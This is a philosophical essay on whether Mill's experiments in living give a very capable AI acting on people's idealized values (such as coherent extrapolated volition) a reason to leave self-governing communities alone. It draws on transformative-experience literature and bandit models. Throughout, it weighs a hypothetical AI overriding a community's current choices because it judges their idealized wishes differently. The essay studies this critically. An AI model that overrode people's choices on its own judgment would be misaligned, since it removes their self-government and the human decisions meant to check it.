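# Mill's experiments in living as a reason for an AI that serves idealized values to protect self-governing communities

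## Mill's argument and the question it raises for AI

An experiment in living is a way of life that people actually adopt and whose results they and others can judge. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that a society should leave room for such experiments partly because everyone else can learn from them. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since proposed a very capable AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, even where this differs from what they want now.

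Suppose such a system exists and a community of a few thousand people in a valley turns down its guidance. The residents keep their own schools, medicine, and rules about work and marriage. The AI concludes that they would choose differently if they understood their situation better, and it has the power to make that change. People outside the valley do not want to move there, but they can watch how it fares over thirty or fifty years and may learn something about schooling or marriage that they would not have learned at home. Does that possible benefit to outsiders give the AI a reason to leave the valley alone, beyond anything it owes the residents?

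A positive spillover, in economics, is a benefit that an activity gives to people who take no part in it. In the valley's case, that benefit is knowledge about how to live.

### Individuality as a good, and experiments as a source of knowledge

In Chapter 3, Mill extends his argument about opinion to conduct. People are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so they benefit from hearing a variety of views. For the same reason, he thinks, they benefit from seeing a variety of lives, and from letting people who want to try a way of life prove its worth in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* calls this case for individuality "two-pronged" because it holds that freedom to develop one's own character is good both for the person who has it and for society.

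The first prong of Mill's argument is that people train their faculties only by choosing. He imagines machines, "automatons in human form", that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the men and women of his own day with them, though he regards those people as starved specimens of what human nature could produce. Since the work would still get done, he locates the loss in the exercise of judgment. Someone whom others guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way might never have to choose, and Mill asks what such a person's comparative worth would be. This comes close to describing life under a benevolent AI. The objection doesn't depend on evidence, so it would stand even if nobody outside the valley learned anything from it.

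Mill then says that he could end the chapter there, but that praise of individuality will not move the people who most need convincing. He therefore tries to show "those who do not desire liberty" that they may be "in some intelligible manner rewarded" for letting others use it. The first reward is that they "might possibly learn something", since somebody has to begin new practices and notice when old truths have stopped being true. Mill expects few people to manage this. Most experiments would not improve on established practice if others copied them, but the few people who do better can grow only in an atmosphere of freedom, so a society that wants their rare successes has to tolerate the other experiments too. The beneficiaries also cannot specify the benefit in advance because, as Mill remarks, if they could see what originality would do for them, it would not be originality.

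Mill adds that innovators also keep existing practices alive, because people forget why they do what they do when nobody challenges them. Later readers tend to overlook this second benefit. On this account, an outsider could gain from the valley without adopting any of its practices.

The historical evidence in the chapter is thin. Mill credits Europe's progress wholly to its "plurality of paths." In his account, Europe's classes and nations took different paths, and although each would gladly have forced the others onto its own, each in time accepted some of the good the others had found. He contrasts Europe with China, which he describes as stationary for thousands of years. Even if that sweeping picture of China were right, the comparison could not isolate the effect of diversity, because the two civilizations differed in many other ways.

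In Chapter 4, Mill considers experiments that go badly. An imagined objector says that laws against gambling, drunkenness or idleness would not hinder any "new and original experiments in living", since people have tried these things and condemned them from the beginning of the world. Part of Mill's reply is that a bad example must on the whole be "more salutary than hurtful", because it displays the painful consequences along with the misconduct. If he is right, the valley's neighbours can learn from its failure as well as its success. But this depends on the consequences being visible. If a community's troubles take forty years to surface, or its leaders hide them, it may mislead its neighbours in the meantime. Mill's reply also doesn't answer the objector's point about repetition, since a town learns very little from its thousandth drunkard that it didn't learn from the first hundred.

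The two prongs give different levels of support to communities that live by inherited custom, which would include many of those most likely to refuse an AI's guidance. Mill says that a person who does something because it is the custom makes no choice, so a strictly traditional community has a weak claim to protection on the first prong. It may have a much stronger claim on the second, as a source of knowledge. Mill allows that customs are presumptive evidence of what experience has taught the people who hold them, and he says that where nearly everyone else conforms, "the mere example of nonconformity" is a service in itself.

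### The liberty principle and "while mankind are imperfect"

Under the liberty principle, which Mill draws from all this, society may use force or the pressure of opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. His own good, physical or moral, is a reason to advise him, argue with him or plead with him, but never a sufficient reason to compel him.

Mill's principle does not cover children or what he calls "backward states of society", whose members he thinks can hope for nothing better than obedience to "an Akbar or a Charlemagne". Whatever one thinks of his use of this exception to excuse despotism, it applies only until people can improve through free and equal discussion, and it doesn't depend on whether the ruler is wiser than they are. An AI might regard all of humanity as backward in this sense, but adults who can learn from argument keep their liberty under Mill's test,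 however much wiser the AI is.

A more serious difficulty is that Mill gives up any appeal to abstract right and rests everything on utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his case for liberty depends on observation of the conditions under which human beings flourish, and so it holds only where those conditions do. At least two of the facts he relies on might no longer hold. First, he argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere must work from general presumptions and will often misapply them. An AI with a detailed model of a particular resident's mind would not be working from general presumptions. Second, he says it is easy to imagine an ideal public that leaves people free in all uncertain matters and forbids only what universal experience has condemned, but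 he asks where anyone has ever seen such a public, and the AI described above is more or less a proposal to build one.

Mill writes that it is useful "while mankind are imperfect" to have different opinions, and likewise different experiments of living. The value of the experiments therefore depends on a defect in the people who learn from them, who try out different lives because they cannot tell by thinking which ones are good. An AI that was far less imperfect might be able to tell, and would then have less to gain from watching self-governing communities.

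Mankind, however, would be about as imperfect as before. Outsiders who could not follow the AI's reasoning could still look at the valley and see how people there were getting on. The value of the trial therefore depends largely on who has to learn from it. The trial adds little if the AI already knows what the valley would show and can explain it in a form that people understand and have good reason to trust. But if people learn such things only by seeing somebody live them, the trial keeps much of its value even alongside a very wise AI. The clause does not affect the first prong, because automatons would be as poor an exchange for human beings as they were in 1859, however well another mind understood the human good.

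### Idealized values, coherent extrapolated volition and protected zones

Current preferences are what people want now, with the information and character they have. Idealized values are what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more as they wish to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), illustrates the difference with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was could tell Fred, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond to box A. The friend could also let Fred make the mistake, so that he chooses boxes more carefully in future. This last option is the closest to Mill, except that only Fred learns from his mistake.

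Idealization can do more than supply missing facts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred's hatred makes him want to kill a man named Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, the wish would horrify him, so his idealized values do not include it. Most disputes over a way of life look more like this case than like the boxes, because nobody can settle them by looking, as one can by opening a box to see whether it holds the diamond.

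Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the wishes humanity would have if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an introduction for newcomers, presents CEV as a goal for an extremely advanced system whose builders are already confident they can give it complicated goals, not for the first such system anyone builds. CEV is one design for an idealized-value AI, meaning a very capable AI that acts on people's idealized values rather than their current preferences.

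An AI built to this design would already stay out of many matters. On Arbital's account, if idealized people all want not to be killed by a rogue machine but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings alone. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish its "spread", and where humanity's course has a lot of spread, he wants the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He also wants the AI to require much stronger agreement to steer people towards a specific outcome than to prevent one. Idealized people might also want communities to govern themselves.

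The hard case is one in which the AI can confidently predict the residents' idealized wishes, those wishes agree, and they go against life in the valley. Disagreement and unpredictability then give the AI no reason to hold back. If outsiders' learning gives it a reason that CEV does not already provide, that reason must apply in this case.

A protected zone is a community or territory where the idealized-value AI does not override people's current preferences. The AI could still offer advice there, and under Mill's liberty principle it could stop the zone from harming people outside. The harder question is whose current preferences rule. Mill warns that under what people call self-government, each person is ruled by everyone else, not by himself. His defense of freedom of association covers adults who join without force or deception. His text therefore gives good support to a zone that any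 adult may leave, but much less to one whose majority keeps dissenters from leaving.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms, Mill's appeal to people who do not want liberty becomes an argument about the AI.

1. People who live differently produce knowledge about how to live.
2. People outside the community can obtain that knowledge and use it.
3. Nobody, the AI included, can obtain it more cheaply, for instance by simulating the community.
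4. Overriding the community's current preferences would destroy it.

The AI acts on the idealized values of outsiders as well as residents, and outsiders have an interest in knowing how to live. If all four premises hold, the AI has a reason to protect zones.

The first premise is the one that Elizabeth Anderson and Ryan Muldoon, two recent readers of Mill, have developed most. It requires that different communities' results not only differ but also bear on what is worth wanting, or at least on how to get it.

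Mill gives two reasons for caution about the second premise. Other people's customs may be a poor guide because the experience behind them is too narrow or has been misread, and even a correct reading may not suit somebody with a different character or circumstances. Outsiders who study the valley face both problems. In chapter 5, however, Mill describes an institution that would help. He says the State should collect the results of many trials and circulate them, so that each experimenter benefits from the others, "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own". He would give the central body a right to know everything that the localities do, but very little power to command them. An AI could do that job better than any Victorian board, although a right to know everything is hard to reconcile with a community's wish to keep the AI out.

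The third of the four premises is the most open to objection. Mill was comparing lived trials with argument and custom, the alternatives people had in 1859. An AI that serves idealized values must be good at modelling minds to do its job, as Yudkowsky's proposal assumes. If it can work out what the residents would want under better conditions, it might also be able to work out what their way of life would show.

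The fourth premise looks almost true by definition, since a valley that the AI has steered shows outsiders what the AI's guidance produces. Smaller interventions can spoil the evidence too. If the AI quietly rescues the valley from every bad harvest and epidemic, nobody sees the consequences that Mill's point about bad examples depends on. But outsiders keep what they have already learned when the experiment stops, so an AI that ended the valley's independence after fifty years of careful records would prevent only further learning. Mill's warning at the end of chapter 3 suggests that this loss could still be large. He says that people who have gone for some time without seeing diversity soon become unable to conceive it. If so, they might not know what to try next.

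The conclusion is only that the AI has a reason to protect such communities, and other reasons can outweigh it. The most obvious is the harm to the residents. Mill defends people who act on their opinions "at their own risk and peril". An adult who stays in the valley knowing what the AI offers outside fits that description fairly well, but a child born there with an illness the AI could cure has not accepted the risk.

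## What living a way of life can teach that reflection cannot

The valley would clearly produce facts that its neighbours could observe, such as how many ten-year-olds read well or how many marriages last. But the first premise concerns knowledge of how to live, which includes knowing what is worth wanting, and a critic may doubt that watching other people can teach that. On this view, watching a community reveals only how well its methods serve its aims, and judging the aims requires reflection.

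### Mill's upbringing as a test of Bentham

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, uses Mill's own life to answer this critic. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and legal reformer whose ideas Mill grew up with, held that pleasure is the good and that one pleasure is better than another only in such respects as intensity and duration. Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind. On Anderson's reading, he had empirical grounds for this belief, and the most important came from his own experience.

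Mill's experiment in living began before he could agree to it. His father, James Mill, taught him at home to make him the best possible advocate of Bentham's greatest happiness principle. The introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, quotes his later remark that the principle had given him a philosophy and even a religion. He also admitted that for two or three years the phrase "reasoning machine" had fitted him fairly well. Only someone who lives by a conception of the good can properly test it, and few people could have been more thorough Benthamites than the young Mill.

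In the autumn of 1826, when Mill was twenty, he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if every reform he was working for came about at that instant. He realized he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. Books, music and debate had also stopped moving him. Anderson counts the breakdown as evidence against Bentham's theories, because Mill was energetically pursuing an aim that was excellent by Bentham's standards and got no pleasure from it. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024), summarizing Anderson, adds that Bentham's theories offered him no remedy.

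Roger Crisp's *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* links the start of Mill's recovery to his reading of the French writer Marmontel. Wordsworth's poems then helped him a great deal, as did his later love for Harriet Taylor, his future wife. Mill made "the cultivation of the feelings" a central part of his ethics. Anderson takes the recovery to support a richer conception of the good, in which some pleasures rank above others and people have to train their feelings as well as their reason.

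Her criterion for a successful test has two parts. A conception of the good must give a person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling, and it must explain and resolve her predicament, accounting for both the crisis and the recovery. Bentham's conception fails the second part because Mill could not use it to explain what had gone wrong or why poems helped him recover.

However, Mill's life alone cannot show whether Bentham's doctrine or something else caused his breakdown. In his *Autobiography*, Mill describes his father as short on tenderness and quick to anger, and says the elder children feared him. A boy raised that way to be a model Christian might have broken down too. Mill also compares his mood to that of converts to Methodism at their first "conviction of sin". A Methodist who came out of despair through faith could claim that her creed explained both the crisis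 and the recovery, and she would certainly find it compelling. Her creed would pass Anderson's test about as well as Mill's new one did. So the test seems much more useful for recognizing that the conception people have lived by has failed them than for choosing a new one.

The critic may point out that the question Mill put to himself was a thought experiment, in which he only imagined the reforms. But his reflection was informative because of the life he had lived before it. He had spent years working for those reforms, and he would probably have answered differently at fifteen.

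### Whether the evidence can reach other people

This evidence was private to Mill, but the argument about the valley needs evidence that the valley's neighbours can use. Mill thought other people could use his. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, points out that Mill opens the *Autobiography* by denying that the public could care about the story because it is about him. He offers it partly as a record of an unusual education, at a time when many people were studying how to improve education.

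Clark reads the book as an account of what human beings in general need to flourish, including the capacity to love and to respond to beauty. He concedes that he has not exactly argued for this and hopes that it will resonate with his readers' experience. First-person evidence reaches other people in roughly this way, as a hypothesis that each reader checks against her own life. Clark also thinks that real lives carry an empirical weight that invented ones lack. He mentions Angela, a diplomat in a book by the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who has to choose between a well-earned retirement and a demanding new job. Because Angela can do only what Haybron imagines she would do, her story can't surprise him in the way that Mill's life surprised Mill.

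Mill's *Utilitarianism* has a more formal way of getting from private experience to a public verdict, which is to ask competent judges, people who have experienced both of two pleasures and can therefore say which is better. Clark argues that these judges' preference for poetry over pushpin, a simple game, is evidence that poetry is better but doesn't make it better. They detect a difference that already exists, just as a trained oil painter can see the difference between zinc white and flake white when other people miss it. If Clark is right, outsiders can use a judge's report as they would any expert's, without having had the experience themselves.

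The competent judges of life in the valley would be people who had lived both there and outside, either because they joined as adults or because they left. Lifelong residents would not qualify, and neither would the outsiders trying to learn from them. But the people who move are not a fair sample, since most of those who leave will have disliked the place.

Mill admits that many people who have known the higher pleasures sink into the lower ones as they age. He defends his judges by replying that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", and that these people have let it die. This may well be true of some of them, but anyone can say it about a judge whose verdict they dislike. The valley's elders could say that emigrants have lost the capacity for its quieter satisfactions, and outsiders could say that the residents never developed a capacity for any others. The painter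 can prove her skill by sorting unlabelled tubes of paint. Without some comparable check on judges of whole lives, outsiders will receive the verdict along with a dispute about who was fit to give it.

### Communities and the rules they live by

In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) treats experiments in living as arrangements that groups try out together over time, rather than as something confined to an individual mind. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon says that larger experiments explore conceptions of the right as well as of the good. They test the rules by which people with different aims can live together, as well as ideas about what makes a life go well. Anderson later turned to a collective case too, the abolition of slavery.

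Muldoon argues against public reason theories, on which political rules are legitimate when they rest on reasons that all citizens share. For him, legitimacy rests on people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else. Drawing on the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, he makes justification part of a process of repeated discovery, with "a permanent competition of perspectives". He also takes from Mill the surprising idea that a society has a firmer foundation when fewer of its members share a conception of the good. Presumably this is because a rule that works among people who want different things doesn't depend on any one set of wants.

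This makes the spillover more plausible. A neighbour can see whether the valley's rule for sharing farm work keeps the peace without knowing what it is like to be a resident, and she can then propose the rule at home. The industrialist Robert Owen made a similar assumption about his model village, New Lanark. Schliesser explains that Owen saw the village as a test of his principles more than of his villagers. But it is hard to tell why a rule works. The work rule may succeed only because everyone in the valley attends the same church and would be ashamed to shirk. If so, a neighbour who copies it will get a different result.

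Muldoon's account also implies that a community can benefit outsiders even if they copy nothing from it. If people's arrangements are justified partly because they could reject them, then outsiders gain some justification for their own arrangements by living near a real alternative that they have looked at and turned down. If an AI closed the valley, they would lose that benefit however good the surviving records were. The benefit depends on outsiders being free to adopt the alternative. It also gives little support to a single isolated zone, because Muldoon's competition needs many perspectives and a valley whose residents all think alike contributes only one.

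Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, distinguishes Mill's case for experiments of living from his case for the liberty principle. Mill defends experiments of living mainly because they educate people, by improving their intellect, character and energy. He defends the liberty principle mainly because a competent adult is likely to be the best judge of his own good. Turner can imagine Mill giving up some of his opposition to paternalism after reading modern behavioural economics, but finds it hard to imagine Mill giving up his support for social diversity. So even if an AI judged people's good better than they do, the educational argument for experiments of living would still apply, unless people could learn as much in a society where everyone lived alike.

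### Experiences that change the person who judges them

Anderson and Muldoon both assume that people can weigh one way of life against another. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives reasons to doubt this in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). She starts from Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has learned all the physics and neuroscience of colour from inside a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before then, Mary cannot tell whether she will find it joyous or frightening, so she cannot say what the experience would be worth to her.

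Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. A personally transformative experience changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks becoming a parent is both for most people. In decision theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Someone deciding whether to have a child based on what it would be like for her cannot assign these values, so Paul concludes that she cannot choose rationally on that basis. Moving to the valley permanently might be a choice of this kind.

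If Paul is right, somebody has to live a radically different life before anybody knows what it is like, which strongly supports real trials. But the same argument implies that the community cannot pass on much of what it learns to outsiders. People who have seen red cannot tell Mary what it is like while she stays in her room. Fiona Woollard, in *Mother Knows Best*, similarly argues that significant barriers prevent people who have never been pregnant from being told what pregnancy is like. The more completely Paul's claim holds, the more it strengthens the first premise of the argument about the AI and weakens the second, that outsiders can obtain the knowledge.

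Many philosophers think that Paul overstates the gap. Elizabeth Harman, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, suggests that a person who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from an evening's babysitting to what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience in advance. Paul replies to Harman that anyone who knew enough beforehand had already been transformed. This reply protects Paul's definition of a transformative experience, but it means that fewer experiences meet it.

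Such knowledge plausibly comes in degrees, except in extreme cases like gaining a new sense. If so, an outsider can learn part of it from residents' accounts. But she can also imagine part of it before anyone has tried living there, which weakens the case for protecting the valley. Outsiders therefore gain most from a trial when its lesson is hard to think of in advance but fairly easy to grasp once somebody has lived it.

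In Jackson's story, Mary knows all the neuroscience, so she could arguably predict which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her, even without knowing what red looks like. Paul sets this possibility aside because ordinary people have no such knowledge. A very capable AI might have it, and might correctly predict that newcomers to the valley would come to love the place. It would still have to decide how much their love counted in the valley's favour.

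Human observers have this problem too. *The Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014), a talk, describes a listener who has one chance to become a vampire and whose friends and relatives, all vampires already, tell her that it is wonderful. She should expect them to say this if being a vampire is wonderful, but also if becoming a vampire makes people like being one. Competent judges, who have lived both ways, don't solve this. They know more than people who have lived only one way, but they compare the two lives using the preferences that the second life gave them. If outsiders who join the valley and residents who leave it all end up preferring their later home, the judges disagree, and it isn't clear whose preferences should settle the matter.

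### Learning from acts that may be wrong

Mill thought society could easily bear the inconvenience of other people's experiments. In the draft paper *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) consider experiments that may wrong somebody. They argue that people should sometimes choose an act that is more likely to be wrong if it would teach them something about morality.

In Popper and Hänni's opening example, your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering dress. You would normally lie, but this time you tell her the truth. Exactly as you predicted, she is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes. You have learned nothing new about Alice, but you may notice that you don't feel you have done anything wrong, and so come to think that you should tell the truth more often. If such cases are real, acting can teach people something beyond the consequences of their acts. The example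 requires treating moral intuitions as a kind of fallible data, which Popper and Hänni openly do.

They give several reasons why imagining the conversation might not be enough. In one experiment they cite, people who believed they could divert an electric shock from five mice to one did so more often than people answering on paper said they would. The study shows that people act differently when they believe the stakes are real, though it doesn't show that they judge better. Thought experiments also let people stop thinking whenever the answer becomes unpleasant.

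Their best reason is that people tend to build imaginary cases out of considerations they already recognize, whereas a real situation can force a new one on them. Someone who has only asked whether an act was just may find herself having to think about mercy. If mercy had never struck her as relevant, she could not have included it in a thought experiment.

Popper and Hänni calculate what such knowledge might be worth. Suppose that a woman thinks it equally likely that animals matter morally and that only humans do. She can flip a coin to decide between a vegan and an omnivorous life, or she can pay $100 for a class in which she butchers and cooks a chicken. The example stipulates that after the class she will know the truth and eat accordingly. The rule for comparing the options is:

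value of an option = sum over theories of (her credence in the theory × the option's value if that theory is true)

A vegan life is worth 1,000,000 either way. An omnivorous life is worth nothing if animals matter and 2,000,000 if only humans do. The draft attaches these figures to the wrong theories. The coin is worth 500,000 if animals matter and 1,500,000 if only humans do, an average of 1,000,000. The class is worth 999,900 or 1,999,900, an average of 1,499,900. That is 499,900 more than the coin, because with the class her diet depends on which theory is true.

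In a second version, her life lasts 10,000 days, she flips the coin daily, and the class comes on day T. The most she should pay for the class is 50 × (10,000 − T), so moral knowledge is worth more when it comes early. (The draft has 100 instead of 50, but the coin would have picked the right diet on half the days anyway.) These sums show what moral knowledge would be worth to her, but the example only assumes that butchering a chicken would provide it.

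Popper and Hänni raise an objection to their own framework. If the woman can already list the possible results and say how each should change her mind, perhaps she can work out the answer without taking the class. They reply with the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment, whose puzzling result about the speed of light helped physicists accept special relativity. A sufficiently clear thinker might have reached relativity from earlier observations, but the experiment made the conclusion much easier to see. Experiments could help in the same way in ethics. They also consider replacing the act with a perfect simulation, but reply that a good enough simulation of a conscious person might itself be a conscious person, whom the experimenter could wrong.

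Popper and Hänni argue that moral experiments are a public good. One person's learning from an experiment leaves no less for others to learn, and it is usually hard to keep others from learning too. People therefore run fewer experiments than would be best for everyone, so Popper and Hänni want society to encourage them, for instance by punishing moral pioneers more lightly. They accept that an onlooker may learn less than the person who acts. But an onlooker need not take the experimenter's word for what is right, because she can add the case to those from which she forms her own intuitions.

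This comes very close to the proposed reason for protecting the valley, and it is open to the same moral complaint, that some people suffer now so that others can act better later. Popper and Hänni reply that someone who refuses to experiment will do more harm herself later, out of ignorance, so she does harm either way. That reply doesn't carry over well to an AI, since the valley's residents would bear the harm while outsiders received much of the benefit. They also reply that a person can put herself in unfamiliar situations and learn from what happens, without ever picking an act because it might be wrong. This fits an AI better, since an AI that respected a community its adult members had chosen would not be staging an experiment on those adults.

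### Whether a life can test its own aims

A commenter on Schliesser's essay restates the critic's doubt. He thinks the question of what is good is a matter of principle that nobody can answer empirically, and that trial and error can only compare ways of reaching the good. The American philosopher John Dewey rejected this division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that people test value judgments by putting them into practice and seeing whether they solve the problems they were meant to, and whether living by different ones works better. The commenter could fairly ask what "better" means before anyone has settled the principle.

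Clark considers how a hedonist would make this point about Mill. The hedonist would say that pleasure was the good all along. Political work stopped giving Mill pleasure and poetry started to, but stamp-collecting would have done just as well. Clark replies that Mill felt he was escaping his father's control and discovering needs that his education had neglected. Mill did feel that way, but a hedonist can explain the feeling too.

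The hedonist will find it harder to deny that Benthamism, as a creed to live by, failed Mill by Bentham's own standard, since it left one of its most devoted students without pleasure. A lived trial can discredit an aim by its own standard, though it cannot show that the standard was mistaken. Still, most of what people disagree about in a way of life, such as hard work, large families or obedience to elders, falls between an ultimate standard and a mere technique. People pursue these things as ends and sometimes find, after living with them, that they no longer want them.

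### Adapted preferences

People also learn to like what they have. Philosophers call a preference adapted when a person has formed it to fit her options. A girl in the valley who has never met a woman with more than six years of schooling may sincerely want no more than that. If so, outsiders can learn very little from her contentment about whether six years is enough.

Gathering testimony from more residents doesn't help much either. Popper and Hänni say of moral experiments generally that ten results that share a flaw should be less persuasive than ten independent ones. If a thousand satisfied residents all went through the same schools and churches, their testimony may be little better as evidence than that of one resident.

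Adaptation has limits, as Mill's own life shows. His father spent years training him to be happy serving Bentham's principle. If he had stayed happy, an onlooker could have credited the training, but he broke down despite it, which is much harder to explain away. In the same way, outsiders should give less weight to praise from people who grew up in the valley than to their complaints, or to praise from newcomers who expected to hate it. Both kinds of evidence depend on people being free to complain, leave and join. A zone that prevents those things may keep its residents contented, but their contentment is weak evidence that its way of life is good.

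This reply does not cover someone who has adapted completely to her way of life and never complains. Outsiders cannot tell from her behaviour whether that life suits her or she has stopped imagining another. They have the same difficulty with many of their own preferences, which gives them a reason to want some contrast with other ways of life but no way to correct for the bias.

### Verdicts that hold only for the people who reach them

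Even a sincere and well-informed verdict may apply only to people who resemble the residents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Moss's argument, which shows how this can happen with statistics. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one, or who hasn't decided, cannot assume that her own chance is a half. Similarly, an outsider who hears that most residents thrive may belong to a group for whom the figure is quite different, and she may not know which of her traits would put her there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* goes further, holding that other people's testimony cannot tell you what it will be like to be you after a personal transformation such as becoming a parent.

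More varied evidence would reduce the problem. If newcomers of different ages and temperaments keep moving to the valley, outsiders can see how people like themselves get on there. The rules that interest Muldoon also apply to more people than personal verdicts do, because a fair way of sharing work doesn't have to suit everyone's character equally well. Concepts may apply most widely. A reader with no taste for Wordsworth can still learn from Mill to ask whether a life of useful work is starving her feelings.

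Some philosophers doubt that people's moral views would converge even under ideal conditions. If they are right, the valley could at most show what suits some people. An AI that serves the idealized values of many people could still use that knowledge, but it would need to find out which outsiders resemble the residents.

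## Models and laboratory experiments on discovery by separate groups

The valley's neighbours may learn something from it about how to live, but they gain from its independence only if they would not have learned the same thing in one large society where everyone could see everyone else's results. Nobody can rerun history to test this, but economists and philosophers have modelled how groups search for better options, and other researchers have put people into groups and controlled who could see whose results. This work also bears on whether a community left to itself would try anything its neighbours could use.

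### Why people who can watch each other try too little

A gambler can play two slot machines. She knows how much one pays on average and knows nothing about the other. Each turn on the unknown machine is one she can't take on the known one, but she learns a little more about which to use from then on. Economists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem to several players who can learn from each other's turns. Each player then has a reason to stay on the known machine and let the others test the unknown one. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player who expects others to join in later may try the unknown machine more now, so that their information arrives sooner.

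Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out a simpler version. In one of their examples, health authorities in different places each decide how many patients should get a new drug. The old drug is the safe option and yields s per unit of time. The new drug is the risky option. If it is good, successes come at random moments and are worth g per unit of time on average, which is more than s. If it is bad, it never works. So one success shows everyone that the new drug is good, and every stretch without a success makes everyone a little more pessimistic.

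Let p be the probability, which all the players share, that the risky option is good. Players who cared only about today would try it while p was above s/g. Patient players go on for longer, because a success would improve all their later choices. If N players wanted the best total result, they would keep trying until p fell to

cutoff for N players = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where μ is the rate at which players discount the future divided by the rate at which a good risky option produces successes. The cutoff falls as N rises, because more players benefit from each success.

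Players who look after only their own payoffs give up earlier. Keller and colleagues consider equilibria in which players respond only to the current value of p. If the players also switch between the options a limited number of times, the group stops at the cutoff for a single player (N = 1), so ten players together gather no more evidence than one would alone. The encouragement effect disappears in this model because the pioneer learns everything from a first success, and nothing the others do later is of any use to her. Ways of life rarely produce such a conclusive success, so some of the encouragement effect might remain when people experiment with them.

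Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, chose values for which a single player should stop when p falls to about 0.23. With the same values, the formula has two cooperating players stop at about 0.16 and three at about 0.13. (Hoelzemann and Klein's table has 0.10 and 0.05, which is what the formula gives if N is squared.)

An AI that cared about all the outsiders would be in the position of the cooperating group. If a thousand communities could adopt whatever one of them discovered, the cutoff with these values would be about 1 in 1,800. The AI would then have a reason to let the valley continue a way of life that it thought was almost certainly worse. This assumes, among other things, that the AI doesn't already know the answer, that a success would be unmistakable, and that it would be worth as much to each of the other 999 communities as to the valley. The formula also doesn't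 depend on whether the residents chose the trial, so it would equally justify forcing a community into one.

Free-riding also depends on whether players can respond to each other's past behavior. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) lets them do so, rather than respond only to p, their shared estimate of the probability that the risky option is good. Fully efficient equilibria then exist if the payoffs contain continuous random noise. If successes arrive as separate events, players can overcome free-riding completely when each success is weak evidence that the risky option is good, and partly when it is strong evidence.

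In Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, two players take turns, and each can see which option the other uses but not what it pays. A player who sticks with the risky option may have had a success, so the other becomes more hopeful and keeps trying it too. Renault and colleagues prove that players in equilibrium always make more trials than they would if the results were public. In equilibria where players don't randomize, a run without successes lasts at least the socially best number of trials and at most twice that.

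This raises a difficulty for Mill's proposal that the State collect and circulate the results of many trials. Prompt publication helps everyone use a result, but also gives each community less reason to produce one.

However, most people in the valley presumably live as they do because they think it right or because they grew up there, not to learn what happens, so the chance to learn from somebody else's trial wouldn't tempt them to stop. These models better describe the neighbours, who can watch the valley and so have less reason to try anything unusual themselves. If too few people try new ways of living in order to learn from them, then communities that live differently for their own reasons provide evidence that everyone else produces too little of. That is a better argument for protecting them than any claim that they are good experimenters.

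### Whether people free-ride in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein tested the model of Keller and colleagues on 100 people in Sydney, who played in groups of two or three and could switch between a safe and a risky option at any moment. In half the groups, the players knew that the risky option was equally good or bad for all of them. In the other half, each player's risky option was independent of the others', so players could learn nothing from watching each other. Before the first success, players in pairs with a shared risky option tried it 59% of the time, compared with 82% in pairs with independent options. In groups of three, the figures were 54% and 84%.

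Part of this gap arises because several people looking at once get bad news faster, so the players who shared an option had good reason to lose hope sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared players at similar values of p, in the range where, in theory, some players may leave the work to others. In that range, players who shared an option still tried it only about 51% of the time, against 78% in the control groups.

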